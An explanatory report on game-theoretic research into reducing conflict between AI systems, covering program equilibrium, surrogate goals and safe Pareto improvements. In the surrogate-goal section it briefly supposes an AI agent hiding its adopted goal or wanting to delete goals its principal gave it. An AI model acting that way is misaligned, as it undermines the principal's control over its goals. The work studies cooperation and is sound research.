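# Game theory as a way to reduce conflict between AI systems whose design is not yet known

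## What AI conflict is and what the theory is for

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to study auctions and price wars, and political scientists use it to study deterrence. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has applied it to future AI systems, hoping to find ways to keep those systems out of destructive conflict with one another.

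AI conflict here means a wasteful failure to agree between AI systems, or between the people and states that deploy them. Examples include a threat that someone carries out and a war that every side would have made concessions to avoid. These failures interest theorists because the parties missed an available agreement that would have left everyone better off.

These researchers don't know how future AI systems will be designed, so they try to prove results that refer only to players, options and payoffs. Such results are architecture-agnostic, meaning that they should hold for any technical design. People disagree about whether they do, and about whether anyone could use them.

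### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, so an altruist has payoffs too. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

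| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more either way, so it "strictly dominates" cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It's also a bad outcome, because both players would get 3 if they both cooperated. Switching to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves every player at least as well off and at least one better off.

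A binding contract to cooperate would solve the problem. Both players agree on what would happen without the contract, so they agree that it helps. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) contrasts this with the game of Chicken, where binding contracts are not enough. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In the paper's version, each driver loses 9 if they crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

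Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third, each dares with probability one sixth, and they crash on average once in 36 games. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 3 on average to each driver, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway expects to get 5 and will refuse the toss. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, no agreement looks good to both of them, and they crash. Asking them what they expect doesn't help much, since each has a reason to claim confidence whether or not they feel it.

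### Why rational parties end up fighting

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins with probability 60%, and each side loses 20 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 40 to A (0.6 × 100 − 20) and 20 to B (0.4 × 100 − 20). Any peaceful division that gives A more than 40 and less than 80 is better for both than war, so it's puzzling that rational countries ever fight. The same puzzle arises if the parties are AI systems disputing computing power. There are three standard explanations.

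One is private information. Suppose A could be strong, as above, or weak, and B can't tell which. A weak A has a 30% chance of winning, so war is worth only 10 to it. Assume A accepts any offer at least as good as war. B could offer 40, which A accepts in either case, and keep 60. Or B could offer 10, which A accepts only if weak, and keep 90. If B thinks there's a 70% chance that A is weak, the low offer is worth 69 on average (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20), which is more than 60. B therefore makes the low offer, and a strong A goes to war. A strong A can't prevent this just by saying it's strong, because a weak A would say the same.

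Another is the inability to commit. Suppose both sides know all the facts, but A is growing and by next year would win a war with probability 90%. War would then be worth −10 to B, so B would hand over the whole territory to avoid it. Today, fighting is still worth 20 to B. A would promise B a permanent share of 30, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it is stronger. If a war now would settle the matter for good, and the territory yields little before A gains its advantage, B does better to attack now.

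Incompatible demands can cause a war even when both sides have complete information and can enforce any deal. Both sides would prefer many possible divisions to war, but they may hold out for different ones, as when A demands 75 and B demands 55. This is the game of Chicken again, with each side waiting for the other to give way.

AI might ease the first two problems. Software can in principle show its workings to an outsider, and it might be able to make credible commitments, that is, bind its future behaviour in a way that other parties can check. But the ability to commit can make the third problem worse, as DiGiovanni illustrates in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In the example, two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that is locked into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's demand only some time after it is locked in. Each has a reason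 to move fast, because a rival that sees a firm demand for 60% does best to settle for 40%. If both lock in their demands before either can verify the other's, they will have jointly demanded 120%, and neither successor can back down.

The obvious fix is a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other parties have committed to. For example, each AI could demand 60% *unless* it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, because an AI that announces it will back down when it meets a high demand invites high demands, and an AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. So the theorists want to find the commitments that make conflict less likely or less harmful, and to have those available before the crude ones, rather than to improve commitment technology in general.

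### The main proposals

Most of the theory concerns three ideas. One is *program equilibrium*, a set of programs, each able to read the others' code, such that no player gains by submitting a different program. It can support cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of 3 for each player, because a program can read the other's code and cooperate on condition that the other program will too.

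A *surrogate goal* is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal (the person or agent an AI acts for) cares about. Thwarting the added goal does not harm the principal. For example, an AI might build a successor that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, so that blackmailers target the surrogate goal. If they then carry out a threat, they destroy nothing of real value to the principal.

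A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how the parties play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. For example, two AIs might bargain exactly as they would have anyway, but agree beforehand that if talks fail, they will abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

The last two ideas overlap, since adopting a surrogate goal can be an SPI under the right conditions. SPIs are also the most direct answer to the difficulty in Chicken, because nobody has to predict or agree on how the game would have gone. Researchers call much of this work open-source game theory, the study of games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code.

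### Who works on this

Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium in 2004, well before anyone built a research programme on AI conflict around it. The programme owes most to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that tries to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale ("s-risks") from advanced AI. The charity began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. On 6 March 2020, it announced its new name, a move to London and a new research director, Jesse Clifton (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

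By then Clifton had already published a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), which drew on game theory, international relations, machine learning and several other fields to look for technical and governance measures against conflict between very powerful AI systems. Its web page gives the publication date as January 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2020 puts it at the end of 2019, so a version was probably public slightly earlier. The charity's concern with suffering motivated the agenda. In its preface, the Center suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

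The second organisation is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, which Vincent Conitzer directs. Its goal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer* page, is a game theory "appropriate for advanced, autonomous AI agents". Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, also at Carnegie Mellon, introduced SPIs in a 2022 paper.

FOCAL got its start from the third organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes grants and does some research of its own. The foundation was founded in 2021 and had a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures. FOCAL's first major grant was $500,000, and the foundation's *Announcements* page lists another $3 million for the lab from the same nonprofit.

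The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds work outside this theory. Its grant list, last updated in December 2024, includes $450,000 for a project on cooperation and negotiation in language models and support for a contest in which learning agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In June 2026 it opened a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of large populations of interacting AI agents (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, with a start date of October 2026, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026).

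The field is small, and the people in it are closely connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Clifton, who has a post at Macroscopic Ventures, among its trustees and Conitzer among its advisers. There is nothing sinister about such ties in a young field, but they mean that when one of these organizations adopts another's idea, this is rather weak evidence that the idea persuades outsiders.

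### What nobody knows about the machines

In 2020 it was unclear whether advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing an explicit goal, a collection of narrow services under human direction, or something produced by training that fitted neither description. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research directions, therefore builds its analysis on a concept meant to stay useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". It deliberately draws its 29 research directions, one of which concerns open-source equilibria, from conceptually diverse areas of AI. The timing of advanced AI was also uncertain. ARCHES cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. Over that much time, a result tied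 to one design might well become obsolete before anyone needed it.

Some of that uncertainty has gone. By late 2026 the systems that companies deploy as agents are mostly built on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and then trained further to carry out tasks. The organisations have adjusted to this change. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) notice that advanced agents are arriving much sooner than it expected, and that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" may have to change. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now lists two main agendas, one on SPIs and the other on how language models acquire malicious traits such as spite.

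Knowing how current AIs are designed leaves several questions open. The AIs that could start a catastrophic conflict may be later systems with a different design, and DiGiovanni says it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to them. It is also uncertain what kinds of commitment such systems could make. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which a counterpart can't read the way it reads a short program. But a model might hand a negotiation to a delegate (a human or AI that makes decisions on behalf of a principal) under instructions that outsiders can audit, which would be close to the setting the theorists study. We also don't know how much of the bargaining people would leave to AIs, or whether AIs that become more capable in general will also reason carefully about unfamiliar bargaining methods.

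### The dispute

Some researchers, including DiGiovanni, want to work on the theory now. Their main worry is that an early decision, by people or by an AI, could remove the option or the incentive to use a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) later. This is called SPI lock-out.

Critics doubt that anyone can apply the results because they see no implementation path, meaning the sequence of steps and actors by which a theorem would change the behaviour of a deployed system.

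Others would leave the theory to later AI systems, arguing that systems advanced enough to need these results may also be able to derive them.

These views overlap. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will likely use SPIs by default, and part of his agenda is to prepare to hand the open questions to AI assistants. He still wants the work done because he thinks the stakes are too high to settle for "likely".

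## Program equilibrium: agents that read each other's code

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can make their cooperation depend on the other's, because each has to act without knowing what the other will do. Program equilibrium makes this possible by having the players act through programs that can read each other's code.

### The program game

Any ordinary game can serve as the base game for a *program game*, in which player A chooses a program p and player B chooses a program q. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. The players then get the base game's payoffs for those actions. We write a(p, q) for A's payoff and b(p, q) for B's.

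The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that a(p′, q) ≤ a(p, q) for every program p′ that A could have submitted, and b(p, q′) ≤ b(p, q) for every program q′ that B could have submitted. The definition extends to more players. Tennenholtz introduced the definition in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) with internet commerce in mind, where simple software agents already placed bids for eBay users. He drew on John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

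The programs follow their instructions and needn't have goals or calculate anyone's interests. The equilibrium condition applies to whoever picks the programs. In episode *49* (Filan, 2026) of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. The program game describes such a charity almost literally.

### Cooperating only with a copy

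Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B switches to any other program while A keeps this one, the texts no longer match and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3, so B has no reason to switch. The same reasoning applies to A. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate without repeated play, reputation or a court to enforce a contract.

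In the base game, B could switch to defection while A's action stayed the same. If B switches programs in the program game, what A's program does also changes, so B can no longer get 5 by defecting.

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The program doesn't make cooperation inevitable, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than to do the same.

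The copy-checking program is also brittle. If B's programmer adds a comment or an extra space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. The programs would defect too if B wrote the equivalent rule "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", or if one player wrote in Python and the other in C++. Players who can talk beforehand might agree on an exact text, but programmers who work separately, perhaps years apart, on software that does much more than play one game are unlikely to produce identical files. A programmer could let the program cooperate with any text on an approved list, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

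Searching the other program's code for a friendly phrase is even worse. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament, around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. The simplest such program runs the other program and copies its action. But if both players submit one, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither produces an answer.

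Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. This version has no limit on the length of the proof, so no real computer could run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the same program under the name DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

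This program is safe against exploitation as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The program cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, so its owner never gets the payoff of 0.

When two of these programs meet, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate, provided k is large enough. This result is less obvious, since each program cooperates only after finding such a proof and neither has an instruction to go first. Most people expect both searches to run out, so that both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% gave that answer.

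### Why the search comes to an end

The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if statement C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C itself. The conditional is written □C → C, where □C means "C has a proof".

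This is odd, because the conditional looks harmless for any C. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If a system could prove that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, the system could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. So a sound system can't, in general, prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. When C is a contradiction, the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

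For two FairBots, however, the system can prove the conditional, because the programs' design makes it true. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose C has a proof. Each program's search would then turn up a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The system can establish this conditional from the code alone.
2. Construct a sentence S that reads "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
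3. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate. Once that proof exists, they do cooperate.
4. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S asserts, which means that this reasoning is itself a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

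The proof of cooperation refers to itself once and has a finite length, so a program with a large enough limit will find it. It avoids the infinite regress of proving that A's program proves that B's program proves that A's program proves something, and so on. Critch showed that the argument still holds when both programs have such limits, even different ones, as long as both are large enough. If the limit k is too small, neither program finds a proof and both defect.

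The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works if they are written differently or in different languages. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since put the theory of length-limited programs into a form that a computer can check, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

The outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove their opponent will take. Critch and colleagues also examined a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will *defect*. Two such programs both defect, even though each gives the other the benefit of the doubt. By the same argument as before, with the two actions exchanged, each finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that this applies to human institutions as well, and that before two organisations open their books to each other, they should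 adopt rules of the form "we cooperate once we know that they will".

Proof-based programs can be slow, because going through every possible string of text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues respond that the theorem holds for any search order, so a programmer could have the program try the known proof first, and two such programs would finish in a fraction of a second. That works for programs that resemble the ones in the theorem, but a harmless program with tangled code may still get no cooperation, because nobody can prove anything about it in reasonable time.

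Few real decisions rest on formal proofs about another party. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, but neither claims to know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof. Much of this work's relevance to less formal agents depends on whether it does.

Another criticism of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that *always* cooperates, and so gets 3 where it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is an improvement when the opponent's author chooses a program strategically. That author might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator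 and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the unconditional cooperator would then do worse against the second program.

### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the idea of running the other program and gives a simple way to stop the loop. With some small probability ε, the proposed program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against this one, and copies that move.

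If ε = 0.05 and two of these programs meet, A's program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates A's program, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it copies that action, and so does each earlier program in the chain, back to the original. Both players therefore cooperate every time and get 3 each. A chain averages 1/ε = 20 runs, made up of the original and 19 simulations. Fewer than one chain in 100 goes past 100 runs.

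Suppose B submits a program that always defects instead. A's program still cooperates 5% of the time, and otherwise it simulates B's program and copies the defection. B gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, which is much less than 3. Defecting only some of the time also gives B less than 3. If B's program cooperates with probability one half, B gets about 2.34. B's program also can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

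A loses little against a constant defector, getting 0.95 on average where a program that always defected would get 1. A larger ε shortens the chains but rewards defectors more. At ε = 0.2, a chain averages only five runs, but a constant defector gets 1.8.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to a later one. He showed that the same method can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game, if the strategies depend only on the previous round. Each resulting program inherits its strategy's strengths and weaknesses, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

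The table compares what the programs do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming a generous proof limit for FairBot.

| Opponent | Copy-checking program | FairBot | Simulating program, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Itself, written differently | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defects | defects | defects | defects 95% of the time |

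Programs of different kinds can also cooperate, as Oesterheld (2022) discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. For example, one program might cooperate if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's simulating program, which either cooperates outright or simulates its opponent and copies the result. So the proof-based program cooperates, and the simulating program does too. In practice, this means programmers don't even have to agree on a method.

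This makes the newer programs more "robust" than copy-checkers, but the word has no agreed definition here. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to his conference poster found the lack of a definition strange. The theorems prove that each pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pair of copy-checkers. The claim that one equilibrium is more robust than another rests on examples and intuition.

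### More than two players

Oesterheld's method breaks down with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number of runs down, but it can leave the program unable to tell who is at fault. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which player 1 can only transfer 3 units of payoff from player 2 to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing a defection by player 3.

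Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulation in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, and the position of the first number below ε determines how many imaginary rounds came before the current one. If there were none, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every player in each earlier round by giving the simulated programs a shortened version of the sequence. Each layer of simulation has fewer rounds left, so the process must stop. Because the program has the whole imaginary history, it can identify who defected first.

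These sturdier programs can support nearly every outcome that copy-checking can if all the players can read the same random numbers. Without shared random numbers, they still support many more equilibria than the 2018 program did, but Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can then support the full range.

### The folk theorem

Copy-checking can support an extremely wide range of outcomes. A player's *minimax* payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can always get 1 by defecting too. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the individually rational payoffs that they can produce when each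 player randomises independently. Economists call results of this form folk theorems, and the best-known ones concern games that the same players repeat many times.

The proof generalises the copy-checking program. The new program contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for anyone who deviates. If all the texts match, each program plays its agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff. Since the agreed strategies give everyone at least that much, nobody gains by deviating.

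In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes both mutual cooperation and some very lopsided deals equilibria. Suppose the plan is for B to always cooperate and for A to cooperate only 60% of the time. A then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B still does better by following the plan, because deviating would bring it at most 1. A could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would give B exactly 1, before B could gain by deviating.

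So the theorem leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach. This may not matter much in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game is symmetric and mutual cooperation is an obvious goal. But it is the main difficulty in Chicken, where a driver's minimax payoff is 1, from swerving when the other dares. The theorem therefore allows A to get 5 and B to get 1, the reverse, or both to get 3. Suppose each driver submits a copy-checking program with the plan that favours them. The texts differ, so each program carries out its punishment, which is to dare. The drivers crash and lose 9 each, even though each program could read the other's code.

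More flexible conditional programs can fail in a similar way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person expects the other to submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never will. The best reply to such a program is one that never gives way, so both people submit one, and they don't meet. Each made the best choice given what they expected, but their expectations were wrong. Although the programs could read each other once submitted, neither had an instruction to give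 way.

Like a binding contract, then, program equilibrium helps players who can't trust each other, but it does much less about incompatible demands.

### What the results assume

The theorems depend on the conditions below. Someone with access to a real pair of agents could test each of them.

- Each program receives the other's code, complete and accurate. A tester can run the disclosed code on many inputs and compare the results with what the deployed agent does. Duclaux and colleagues have begun to study partial transparency, in which a program has only some information about its opponent. A neural network may not be readable in the required sense, though language models can write ordinary programs to play for them, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.
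- The submitted program makes the final decision. The condition fails if its owner can override it, replace it or switch it off after the other side has relied on it.
- The players submit their programs simultaneously. If one side can read the other's program and then revise its own, they are playing a different game.
- Every program stops and gives an answer in the time available, and computation costs little compared with the stakes. Tennenholtz guaranteed the first part by using a programming language without loops. For other programs, a tester can measure running times against realistic opponents.
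- Everyone agrees to take part. Trading firms already let algorithms play against each other, but they keep the code secret, because in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, disclosure only helps the rival.
- The players know one another's options and payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theory to players with private information, using programs that can also reveal that information on conditions.
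- Each player correctly anticipates the programs that the others submit. An experimenter can ask for predictions before disclosure and compare them with the actual programs.
- Copy-checking needs identical texts. Proof-based cooperation needs a sound proof system, code that is simple enough to analyse and a search limit above the required threshold. Simulation needs the ability to run the other program on any chosen input, a program that can't detect when it is in a simulation and, to reach the full range of outcomes, random numbers that all the players share.

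## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) also leave incompatible demands incompatible, but they make a failed negotiation less harmful. They are meant to do this without giving either side a reason to demand more.

### How a surrogate goal moves a threat

Suppose an AI agent manages the money of a woman running for office. A blackmailer demands $200 and threatens to spend $100 on attack adverts if the agent refuses. The adverts would do $1,000 of damage to her campaign. If the agent gives in half the time and the blackmailer carries out every threat that fails, he makes $50 on average (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100) and she loses $600 (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000).

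Now she changes the agent so that it cares as much about the blackmailer burning $100 of his own money as about him spending $100 on attack adverts. Burning the money doesn't harm her, but the agent responds to this threat exactly as it did to the old one, so it still pays half the time. If the blackmailer makes the new threat, he again gets $50 on average, and her average loss falls to $100 because she loses nothing when the agent refuses to pay.

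So far he has no reason to prefer the new threat. To give him one, she makes the agent care slightly more about burnt money, so that a threat to burn $95 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on adverts. He then makes $52.50 on average by threatening to burn money, $2.50 more than with adverts, so he switches to that threat.

Her bargaining power stays the same because the agent is just as likely as before to give in to any particular demand. If the blackmailer's best demand was $200 before, it is still about $200. DiGiovanni calls such a policy "concession-equivalent". It requires only that the agent respond to the two threats alike, not that its values change in general. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests the same surrogate goal, which concerns a threatener burning their own money, in agents built on language models.

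The candidate still loses $100 on average because a surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion. She could also try to make blackmail less profitable, but blackmailers might then punish her to discourage others from doing the same, and they would aim the punishment at what she originally cared about. If her change of goals instead made blackmail more profitable, she would attract more of it. Tobias Baumann discussed both dangers in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) and concluded that the change should be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral".

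### Why the blackmailer has to believe it

The blackmailer chooses his threat based on what he thinks the agent cares about, so the candidate has a reason to bluff. If she could convince him that the agent cares about burnt money when it doesn't, he would make threats that the agent could ignore. He knows this, so he has a reason to doubt any announcement she makes.

If he mistakes a real change for a bluff, he'll threaten her with adverts as before. The agent still cares about adverts and responds as it always did, so she is no better or worse off than without the surrogate goal. She could compensate him for his doubts by making the agent respond to $80 of burnt money as it would to $100 of adverts, though this would make blackmail somewhat more profitable.

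Once an agent has adopted a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, because anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier to announce the change before making it. He hoped that advanced AI would reduce the problem, since a threatener might be able to run a faithful simulation of the agent, or the developers could build the surrogate goal in from the start.

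A surrogate goal should concern something that hardly ever happens otherwise, so that it doesn't distract the agent from its real work. Baumann's example was a sphere of platinum exactly 42.82 cm across. It also helps if the goal has no upper limit, because a blackmailer who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to burn more money, or make a bigger sphere, instead of adding a threat against the original goal. The surrogate threat should also stay about as easy to carry out as the original one. That is hard to arrange if, say, the price of platinum changes or, as Baumann noted in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the parties have private information about how attractive each threat is.

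The agent may also want to undo the change. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it. Baumann proposed making the agent value keeping its new goals, though he wasn't sure this was satisfactory.

### From a blog post to a general theory

Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann credited him with the idea and gave it its current name in the 2017 post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, independently considered a similar idea.

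Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) gave a more formal treatment in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, a shorter version of which had appeared at a conference the year before. In their setting, each player hands a game over to a representative. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the game as well as they can. But the players could also agree on instructions that limit the representatives to some of the available actions and have them value the outcomes differently from the players. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether some such instructions would leave every player at least as well off as the default instructions, however the representatives would have played by default.

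In DiGiovanni's more general definition, p is the way all the parties will play, and P is the set of ways they might play. An SPI is a transformation f such that, for every p in P, each player gets at least as much when the parties play f(p) as when they play p. Most versions also require that at least one player sometimes gets more.

The campaign example roughly fits this definition. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on the agent paying half the time. If the agent pays with some other probability, the blackmailer still does at least as well by threatening to burn $95 as by threatening to spend $100 on adverts, and the candidate still escapes the damage whenever a threat fails.

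### The two assumptions

Comparing two games without predicting how either will go requires assumptions about how play in one relates to play in the other; Oesterheld and Conitzer used two such assumptions.

One assumption is that players never use strictly dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Removing these actions should not change how players play the rest of the game. Removing one action can make another dominated, so the process repeats until no strictly dominated actions remain.

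The other assumption is that players treat isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be matched one to one so that each player's payoffs in the second game are a rescaled version of that player's payoffs in the first. Rescaling turns every payoff v into mv + b, with m greater than zero, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both m and b can differ between players but must be the same for all outcomes. Since the scale is arbitrary, a player who maximises expected payoff has the same incentives in both games.

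These assumptions require the players to be consistent, but not to reach any equilibrium. Real players might be inconsistent because they respond to the names of the actions or the setting as well as to the payoffs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), also by Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends this reasoning to other constraints on how play in different games might be related.

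Under these assumptions, finding an SPI means finding a new game that is isomorphic to the old one once dominated actions are removed from both. Each remaining outcome in the new game must also be at least as good for every player as the corresponding outcome in the old one.

### Chicken with a way to concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, which is to concede.

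| | 2 dares | 2 swerves | 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so conceding is strictly dominated and player 2 would never do it. Without the option to concede, the game is ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. Both players can therefore gain if they commit to using this option and sharing the payoff.

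They do this through a *token game*. Each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, then both reveal what they wrote. The words matter only because the players have already committed to act on them as follows.

| On the papers | What the players then do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve | −2, −2 |
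| 1 "dare", 2 "swerve" | 2 concedes and 1 pays 2 three units | 5, 3 |
| 1 "swerve", 2 "dare" | 2 concedes and 1 pays 2 five units | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 2 concedes and 1 pays 2 four units | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v from ordinary Chicken has become 0.5v + 2.5. For example, (−9, −9) has become (−2, −2), and (5, 1) has become (5, 3). The token game is therefore isomorphic to Chicken, and the players should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Neither can end up worse off, even if each expects the other to swerve, the belief that ruled out an ordinary agreement.

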